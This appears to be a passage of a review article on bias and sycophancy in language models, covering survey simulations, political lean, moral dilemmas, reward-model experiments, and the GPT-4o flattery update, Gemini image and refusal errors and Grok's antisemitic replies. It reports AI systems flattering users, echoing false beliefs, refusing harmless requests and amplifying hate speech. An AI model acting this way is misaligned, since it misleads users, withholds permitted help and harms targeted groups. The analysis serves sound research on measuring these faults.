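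Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, found this pattern when they compared simulated people based on GPT-4o with real respondents to a US survey by the Pew Research Center. In the survey, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap between how the two sides rated Democrats was 1.63 points among real people and 1.26 among simulated people. But d, which is the gap divided by the spread of ratings within each side, was 2.21 for real people and 3.63 for simulated people. These figures imply spreads of 0.74 and 0.35. GPT-4o understated the average hostility between the two sides and made the people within each side much too alike.

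When a question has only two possible answers, errors in the average and in the amount of disagreement cannot occur separately. If simulated support is 80% and real support is 60%, the simulation overstates support and understates disagreement. Studies that use yes-or-no questions therefore cannot show whether a model's answers express stronger views than people hold or just repeat the most common answer too often.

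### Groups whose members sound alike

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) made it possible to check, across many topics, whether a model's answers vary as much as people's do. It used 15 Pew polls to calculate how often each of 60 US demographic groups chose each answer, and testers can compare these shares with the model's probabilities. Some models trained on human feedback put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, as preference collapse would predict.

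Later models were less extreme, but their answers were still too uniform. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, collected 100 answers for each group from each source, and placed every answer on a five-point scale. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people for nearly every group and measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 usually covered only about three of the five points.

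Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 did not make its text as varied in meaning as people's. It produced as many unusual words as people did, but only because the text had turned into nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also asked outsiders to answer as members of each group. On several questions, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what members said about themselves. When asked about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border, exaggerating a trait that had little to do with the question. Using a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually brought the answers closer to those of members.

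The uniformity is better established than its cause. Wang and colleagues attribute it to next-word training, which they say rewards the likelier answer. But in theory, that training makes a model match the mix of answers in its training text. One of their four models had learned from examples with the moralising answers removed, and its answers were still too uniform, so safety training is not necessary for the effect. Supervised fine-tuning could be a cause, but the experiment did not isolate its effect because the team did not test the models before fine-tuning.

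### Longer life stories

Kang and colleagues tested whether richer descriptions would help. They used pretrained models to write about 40,000 invented life stories, averaging 2,500 tokens, in the form of answers to open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They then matched the stories to real survey participants by age, education, party and other characteristics, and gave each story to a pretrained model before asking it the survey's questions.

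Simulated people based on short descriptions were far less partisan than real people. When Mistral-Small received only a list of characteristics, the gap in ratings of Democrats was 0.05 points, compared with 1.63 among real people. When it received life stories, the gap rose to 1.02. The distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers more than halved, from 0.174 to 0.080. Across the five pretrained models and two parties, the life stories gave the closest match to real answers in eight of ten comparisons.

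Mistral-Small's simulated people disagreed more within each side than real people did, with a spread of about 1.02 compared with 0.74, whereas GPT-4o's disagreed less. A pretrained model can therefore undershoot a group's average view while overstating the disagreement within it.

The direction of the error also depended on the question. Another survey measured how much people overestimate the other party's hostility. When Qwen2.5-72B was given a list of characteristics, its simulated Republicans overestimated it by 4.5 points, compared with 1.18 for real people. In the Pew survey, the same model with the same kind of prompt showed almost no hostility gap (0.09 points, compared with 1.61 for real people). With life stories, it came much closer on both surveys, at 1.06 and 0.94 respectively. More detail improved these simulations, whereas past posts made most of the X simulations too partisan.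 The two studies used different models and material, so they do not show which kind of detail helps.

### Accurate totals and exaggerated groups

A simulation can predict a whole population well while distorting the groups within it. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o vote in the 2020 US presidential election as residents of 21 states, using invented profiles based on population data. The model first guessed each resident's ideology and then chose a party. Its predicted Republican vote shares were off by a state-weighted average of 5.2 percentage points.

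Simulated men preferred the Republicans by 47.6 points (roughly 74% to 26%), while real men preferred them by 2 points (51% to 49%). Errors like this may not show in the total, because an exaggerated lean in one group can cancel an exaggerated opposite lean in another.

GPT-4o also exaggerated how strongly ideology predicts votes. Among real voters, each step towards "extremely conservative" on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a Republican vote by about 4.6. Among simulated voters in the 2024 election, each step multiplied the odds by about 141. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the model predicted ideology and then based the vote on its own prediction, while real people's survey answers contain mistakes and changes of mind.

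### Moderate averages and single issues

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. The current version includes GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models answered in each of the three roles. Most looked moderate beside the politicians on the main left–right dimension. But on 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people, every model fell on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat.

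Scores on single issues were often more extreme than overall scores. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Averaging these issues would make the model look more moderate than it was.

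On Aldahoul and colleagues' measure of consistency, the models are closer to strong partisans than to the median voter, although the researchers liken them to moderate voters who hold a mixture of strong views. The measure is the variance of 46 answers, with each conservative answer coded as +1 and each liberal one as −1. If a share p of the answers is liberal, the variance is 4p(1 − p). The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to a split of about 82–18 between the two sides. Strong partisans had a variance of 0.61, and the median voter had 0.79, or a 73–27 split.

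This does not necessarily mean that the models hold partisan views. The prompt asked for the answer of "a U.S. voter", and the team set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most likely answer. If most voters take the liberal side on 40 of the 46 questions, a model that always gave the majority's answer would look like a committed Democrat. Comparing each answer with the majority's would distinguish this effect from a real leftward lean.

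Fine-tuning seems to produce much of the pattern. Three pretrained models mostly scored near the political centre, and their fine-tuned versions scored 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to strong Democrats. But the pretrained models may score as moderate partly because they answer inconsistently. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded a fourth because it always chose whichever answer came first.

### Moral choices

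Comparisons outside politics also show several kinds of error. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how language models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is the tendency to prefer doing nothing over taking an action that might cause harm. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same.

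Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not have this bias, so the models cannot have been amplifying a human one. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people and so understated human selfishness.

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both the omission bias and the "no" bias, while the pretrained version had neither. As with the lean on policy questions, these biases appeared after pretraining.

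Some of the "no" bias may come from the format of the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, varying the order and wording of the answers. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from wording and position. In several of the newest models, reversing the question showed almost no bias, but the fuller test found a lasting preference for one verdict. When the models answered in free text and another model recorded their decisions, the results mostly agreed with a separate graded measure of their views. Huang's findings do not explain the stronger omission bias, because that is a preference for inaction rather than for a particular word.

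*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) compared older models' choices about whom a self-driving car should save with people's choices. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but seemed to apply these preferences with fewer exceptions.

### The claim that models generally amplify human bias

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in a short commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They write that effects are typically larger in models' output than in the training data and the people who produced it. They cite five studies for this claim and present no new data.

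Three of the five illustrate the difficulty. The moral dilemmas give evidence of amplification for omission bias, but not for altruism or the habit of answering "no". One study concerns image generation, where Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the apparent amplification to mismatches between captions and prompts. Another found that models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard English. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the stereotypes behind those judgements were more negative than anything people now willingly say. This compares a hidden test of the models with what people say openly, and people may hold prejudices they do not admit to.

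The claim also combines two baselines, although a model can exaggerate a group's beliefs while matching its training text.

Some simulated people show less bias than real ones, which counts against the claim that models typically amplify human bias. In the Pew comparison, pretrained models given short descriptions showed less than half the hostility of real Democrats and Republicans, and GPT-4o's simulated partisans were also less hostile on average than real ones. The commentary's objection that cleaner training data would not be enough is better supported, because the "no" bias in the moral dilemmas appeared in a fine-tuned model but not in its pretrained version. To show that amplification is typical, researchers would have to choose the biases before seeing the results and measure each one the same way in models and people.

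## Experiments on agreement with the user

In the persona experiments, a researcher told the model whom to imitate. Users can also move a model's answers without asking for anything, by stating an opinion or describing themselves. The standard test asks a question neutrally, asks it again with the user's view added, and calculates

shift = share of answers that agree with the view when the user states it − share that agree with it when the user does not.

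Suppose a chatbot supports a road charge in 60% of its answers to the neutral question. If it supports the charge 85% of the time when the user does, the shift is 25 points. If its opposition rises from 40% to 60% when the user opposes the charge, the shift is 20 points. Testing both views shows whether the model moves toward the user's view or becomes more favourable to the charge whenever a user expresses an opinion.

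In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with prompts that only implied the user's view. Each prompt began with a short biography of an invented user, which could suggest that the person was liberal or conservative, and then asked a political question. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that such a person would probably favour. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested factual questions, adding hints such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or challenging the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma's team also found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

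Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that these tests are ambiguous. A model that changes its answer in response to a user's biography may be personalising it, and one that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may have been unsure to begin with. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

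### Separating a message from its content

Adding an opinion to a question also makes the conversation longer, which can change the answer by itself. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured the two effects separately in eight models. They tested nine cognitive biases, such as anchoring (relying too heavily on a first number) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), but did not test agreement or political slant.

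Each model faced the same decisions with no earlier message, after a neutral message from the user, and after a user message that showed one of the biases. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, but the team ignored its sign, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest possible bias. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Bias with no earlier message | Effect of a neutral message | Further effect of biased content | Total effect |
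|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |

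Biased content significantly reduced bias in five of the eight models, significantly increased it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had no significant effect in DeepSeek or Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the bias score by 0.035, but a study without the neutral message would have found that a biased user raised the score by 0.051. A message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, did not affect that bias in the models more than it affected other biases.

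Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models trained to avoid bias react against obvious signs of it. They did not compare models before and after such training, so this remains a guess. Using the score's absolute value also hides reversals, since a change from 0.4 to −0.4 counts as no change. The results show that a sycophancy test needs a neutral message as a control, but not that stating a political opinion would make a model less likely to share it.

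### How the user words a claim

The size of the shift also depends on how the user states the opinion. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), 14 models answered about 42,000 factual questions. They answered each question without a suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with an incorrect one. The suggestions came in 21 wordings, which varied features such as the user's confidence, expertise and source.

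Every model was most accurate when given correct suggestions and least accurate when given incorrect ones. Seo and colleagues define the sycophancy rate as the share of questions the model answered correctly without a suggestion but got wrong after an incorrect one. If a model answers 60 questions correctly without a suggestion and misses 15 of them after an incorrect one, the rate is 25%. Larger models had lower sycophancy rates.

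The strongest wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, this wording reduced average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next strongest wording attributed the claim to an unnamed expert and reduced accuracy by 16 points. But the first wording also changes the question. A user who says what "we" think and then asks what "we" think may want the same answer back, so repeating it is not clearly sycophantic.

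Claims of expertise, authority over the model and social pressure made little difference. Within each category, accuracy varied by at most two points between wordings, although any suggestion still had some effect. Earlier studies found that authority mattered more. Seo and colleagues think this is partly because those studies included disputable questions, such as who the father of physics is. If so, their own results may understate how much a user's claimed authority affects political answers.

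### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and a reply that corrects it. Only these mixed pairs can teach a reward model to favour agreement over correction. For each mixed pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

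A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose all corrections are equally good, nine in ten agreeing replies beat them 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average gap is

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09.

Training on this reward with a very large KL weight would make agreement slightly rarer. With a weight of 1, it would raise agreement from 50% to 57%, because the absurd replies would almost disappear and the other agreeing replies score higher than the corrections.

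The bias toward agreement favours whatever the user believes, not one side of a debate. Raters can prefer replies that agree with the user whether that user supports or opposes a road charge, so balancing the two sides in the training data does not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt.

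The experiments measured the gap between the scores that public reward models gave to agreeing and accurate replies. The prompts included false suggestions and challenges to the model's first answer. In one, a user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guessed that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

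The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The instructions may also have affected the gap, because they told the model not to admit any doubt when agreeing, and a reward model may give confident answers higher scores.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. This time, a fine-tuned model wrote its replies without either instruction. Increasing the number of attempts made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the other prompts.

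This result is partly unsurprising, since reward scores were used both to group the prompts and to choose the replies. But the gap came from replies that another model wrote on instruction, and it still predicted the direction of change in ordinary replies. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, although that comparison does not show that the raters' bias caused the difference.

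### Personal advice from models and people

Factual tests miss replies that flatter the user while contradicting what they said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement but approves of the person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy and measures it in 11 models. The GPT-4o version it tested was older than the one OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

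They calculated an endorsement rate:

replies that approve of the user's action ÷ replies that explicitly approve or disapprove.

On 3,027 requests for advice, the rate was 39% for human replies and averaged about 87% for the models, a difference of 48 percentage points. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, so they may not reflect what most people would say. The rate leaves out replies that took no explicit position, so for the typical model it covers only about 885 of the requests.

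According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which means about 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of 49%. The paper's charts show each model's difference from the human rate, which was 39% for advice and zero for a set of Reddit posts. A relative increase from zero is impossible, so the difference for the Reddit posts can only be in percentage points. For advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate, or about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. The models therefore approved of advice-seekers' actions more than twice as often as people did.

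The 49% is probably the average for three datasets (48, 51 and 47). If so, it is only partly a comparison with people, because the 47% is the models' endorsement rate for 6,560 statements about harmful or otherwise questionable actions, and the paper's chart gives no human rate for those statements.

The 51% comes from 2,000 posts in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model guessing at random would have sided with the user about half the time. The 51% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Showing a lean towards the user would require a comparison with posts in which the community sided with the writer. It would also help to present the same conflicts as somebody else's and see whether the verdict changed.

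Cheng and colleagues also ran three trials with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who were supported rated themselves more in the right than those who were criticised, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points in the three trials. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had been supported apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised.

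These trials compare support with criticism, so they do not show how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say people often took neutral replies as approval.

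People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, which fits the explanation that models learn to agree from human ratings. This result does not test the suspicion that people who write the prompts are more biased raters, because no independent group rated the same replies.

### When adapting to the user is legitimate

In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues tested six models on 418 statements from a German website that helps voters choose a party. They repeated the test with descriptions of the leaders of six parliamentary groups. One version presented the politician as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz"), and the other told the model it was the politician ("You are Friedrich Merz"). Each answer scored 1 if it matched the party's answer, 0.5 if only one of the two was neutral, and 0 if they were opposite.

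The table shows how closely ChatGPT-3.5's answers matched the politician's own party, as a percentage.

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |

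The average increase was 8.9 points when the politician was the user and 8.6 when the model had to play the politician. Neither version came close to matching a party fully. When the user was the AfD's leader, the answers still matched the conservatives and the FDP better than the AfD.

Batzner and colleagues conclude that the model was personalising its answers to the context rather than flattering the user. The 2025 version of *GermanPartiesQA* by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues calls the effect persona-based steerability and defines it as a systematic shift towards a persona's documented positions, whatever the reason.

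This argument works for "You are" prompts, since a model asked to play a conservative politician should give conservative answers. It is weaker for "I am" prompts, because users who describe themselves have not asked the model to share their opinions. Both prompts had similar effects, which may mean that the model treats information about the user as an instruction to agree, the behaviour that sycophancy tests are designed to detect. The definition does not rule this out, because it ignores the reason for the shift, so a flattering model would also satisfy it.

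The difference is clearer when a user only mentions a party. Suppose a resident tells the city's chatbot that they have just come from a Green Party meeting. If they ask how the Greens view the road charge, the answer should describe the party's position. If they ask whether the charge reduced traffic, the mention should not change the answer. If they ask whether the charge is a good idea, the chatbot could reasonably say more about air quality, which the resident may care about. But if it also changes its verdict and leaves out the cost to low-income drivers, it meets all three of Li and colleagues' proposed conditions for sycophancy: a cue, a move towards it and a loss of relevant considerations.

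The German experiment cannot show how often this happens. Its prompts presented the user as a famous politician, so the model may have responded to "I am" by role-playing, and the one-word answers left no arguments to compare. A passing mention of the user's identity may also have a smaller effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests users' backgrounds separately from loaded terms and premises, and cites evidence that a model can respond differently to a user's stated opinions than to the user's identity.

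*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between stating a belief and requesting evidence about it. Some of its 160 prompts ask for evidence that supports or challenges the user's view, while others state the view and then ask a plain question. The plain questions come in opposite forms, such as whether abortion is "totally justified" or "totally unjustified", so that a habit of answering yes is not mistaken for agreement with the user. The six models adapted their answers to the prompts even on factual topics. This is a clearer failure than following a persona, because a user's opinion about gravity is no reason to change the answer.

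### Correcting the reward, and correcting it too far

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = w × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Here w is the KL weight, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward / w) for agreeing and correcting replies. Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.847 more than every correction. With w = 1, ordinary training would raise the rate to 37%. A penalty of 0.847 on agreeing replies would keep it at 20%.

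The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one stays closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, but they did not train a model with it. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Whether the penalty would preserve the other benefits of training remains untested.

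Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. This penalty could be too weak on some prompts and too strong on others. Both versions require a program that reliably detects agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. On contested political questions, there is often no false belief to identify.

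Applying the penalty to true beliefs could make a model needlessly contrarian. Suppose a model agrees 90% of the time with users who are right, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. A penalty of 0.847 would reduce agreement to 79% at weight 1 and to 0.2% at weight 0.1. Reward models that score correct answers higher would offset some or all of this effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models with extra training, which left the models favouring agreement less than human raters did. This is direct evidence of overcorrection in the reward models' preferences, but it does not show how often a chatbot trained on those preferences would contradict its users.

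Seo and colleagues measure needless disagreement in a model's replies with a regression rate, the share of questions that the model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user suggests the correct answer. Larger models had lower rates, so their resistance to false suggestions did not come from rejecting whatever users said. The study did not compare models before and after training against sycophancy, so it does not show how that training affects the rate.

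The scoring may also miss some needless disagreement. It accepts any reply that contains the correct answer, so a model asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, would be marked correct for replying "It isn't Canberra, it's Sydney". A developer who trains a model against sycophancy should measure the rates of both sycophancy and needless disagreement before and after training, because a model that rejected every suggestion would have a sycophancy rate of zero.

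## What happened in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. A year earlier, Google had suspended part of its Gemini chatbot after an attempt to make its pictures of people more diverse also made them inaccurate. Both companies published accounts of what they had intended and what happened. Unlike laboratory measures of sycophancy, these accounts cover products in everyday use, but they contain few numbers. Independent audits provide numbers, but auditors seldom know what slant the developer intended.

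### Rewards that favoured the wrong trait

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make GPT-4o's default personality in ChatGPT more intuitive and effective, but the model tended to give replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

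OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The exponential-tilt formula shows how a modest change in the reward mix could do this. Suppose agreeing replies score 0.2 lower than candid ones on the main reward but 0.3 higher on user feedback. If feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, agreeing replies score 0.05 lower overall. With a KL weight of 0.1, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would then agree 13% of the time. If feedback makes up 50%, agreeing replies score 0.05 higher overall, and the same model would agree 29% of the time. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

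Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. As in over-optimisation, the measures OpenAI relied on had improved while the replies got worse. But OpenAI had changed the reward itself, so stopping training earlier might not have helped.

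OpenAI did not say how often the model flattered users before and after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown. Most of the increase was a side effect, because nobody had asked for insincere praise. Part of it may have been overshoot, since OpenAI wanted a supportive personality.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model. If the company is right about the prompt, a few lines of instructions partly offset a slant that came from training.

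A 2026 case from the same company is unrelated to politics but has better data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common in its responses as in others.

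A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to responses without the personality. Some of the remaining third of the mentions may have been appropriate, as when a user asked for a fantasy story. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI found the first link to the cause only after the release of GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again. OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

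The theorem by Shapira and colleagues predicts this kind of side effect, in which a trait grows because high-scoring answers tend to have it. Anyone can count mentions of goblins with a word search. But if a reward slightly favoured one side's way of framing taxes, the same process could run for several model generations before anyone noticed.

### A correction that ignored the context

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after introducing it. The problem came from tuning the model to show more variety. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that users who asked for football players, or for someone walking a dog, would probably want a range of people, but those who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical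 setting, should get what they asked for.

Some of the pictures were instead "inaccurate or even offensive". Raghavan said this happened because the tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and because the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests entirely. He said the model would "overcompensate in some cases" and be "over-conservative in others".

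The first fault is mainly one of scope. Google wanted Gemini to show a variety of people when a request left the choice open, but Gemini also did so for other requests. If a user asks for a picture of a historical council whose members were all men, the accurate share of women is zero, even if a higher share would be ideal for a picture of football players. Raghavan does not say that Gemini showed too much variety when a request left the choice open, and his post gives no figures for either kind of request.

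The refusals are better evidence of overshoot, because Google found that the model was more cautious than intended. Without a refusal rate, though, nobody outside the company can tell how much more cautious it was.

### Instructions to Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version of it replies to posts on the social network X. Both of its 2025 episodes involved the system prompt. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the first followed an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its normal review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

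Grok raised the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The reply called the claim "highly debated" and gave some of the arguments for it, so its most obvious fault was that it was off topic.

xAI described the instruction but did not quote it, so it is unclear whether this was overshoot. Grok complied if it was told to bring up the topic in every reply, but applied the instruction far too widely if it covered only questions about South Africa. In either case, xAI disowned the change, so the episode does not show a company misjudging how strongly it had steered its own model.

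In a worse episode in July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This happened a few days after Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve its responses, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In an explanation quoted at length in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, xAI said that a code change on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours.

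xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It concluded that three instructions had caused Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions. xAI had told Grok that it was not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It had also told Grok to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and to write engaging replies that sounded human.

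This resembles sycophancy more than an overshoot along a left–right scale, because the direction came from the posts Grok was answering. It could also have involved amplification, if the replies were more extreme than those posts. Testing that would require scoring the posts and replies on the same scale, and xAI published no such comparison. The instructions also set no limit, and "reflect the tone" did not exclude tones that the company would find unacceptable.

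xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that the instructions changed and the model did not. But instructions work only through a model, and Bućan and colleagues found that different models respond differently to the same persona. xAI could have tested its claim by giving the same three lines to another company's model and the same posts to answer.

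### Why incidents are a poor guide to frequency

In all of these cases, the explanation comes from the company responsible. Outsiders could not rerun the training of GPT-4o or Gemini, and xAI reported what it concluded from its ablations but not the results. The explanations may well be correct, but a company has an interest in blaming a cause that is narrow and already fixed, and OpenAI described its explanation of the GPT-4o update as an early assessment.

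The cases are also a biased sample, because people noticed them only when the output was strange or offensive. If a company's update had raised support for a road charge from 60% to 70% of answers, no single reply would have looked odd. A count of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often steering goes too far. It also leaves out nearly all the cases in which a company tried to steer a model and its answers hardly changed.

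*ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which Grok and Arya, a chatbot marketed to conservatives, still often gave left-leaning answers. If their developers wanted conservative answers throughout, these are cases of undershoot.

Regular testing would give a less selective record. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for asking models the same questions daily or weekly, partly to detect changes that companies do not announce. But a single weekly test at a random time would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within the 16 hours of Grok's July episode.

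### Six models before the Swedish election

The largest of the recent audits covered Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from websites that help voters choose a party, with 77 writing tasks such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models received all 24,717 prompts in Swedish and produced 148,302 responses.

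Another language model labelled each response as wholly for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against, wholly against or a refusal. A model's position on a proposal is

(2 × wholly for + mostly for − mostly against − 2 × wholly against) ÷ all responses except refusals.

Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly for a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, 1 mostly for it, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. On a scale from −2 (wholly against) to 2 (wholly for), its average position was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged 0.83. The table lists this proposal and five others on which Grok's position differed markedly from the other models'.

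| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
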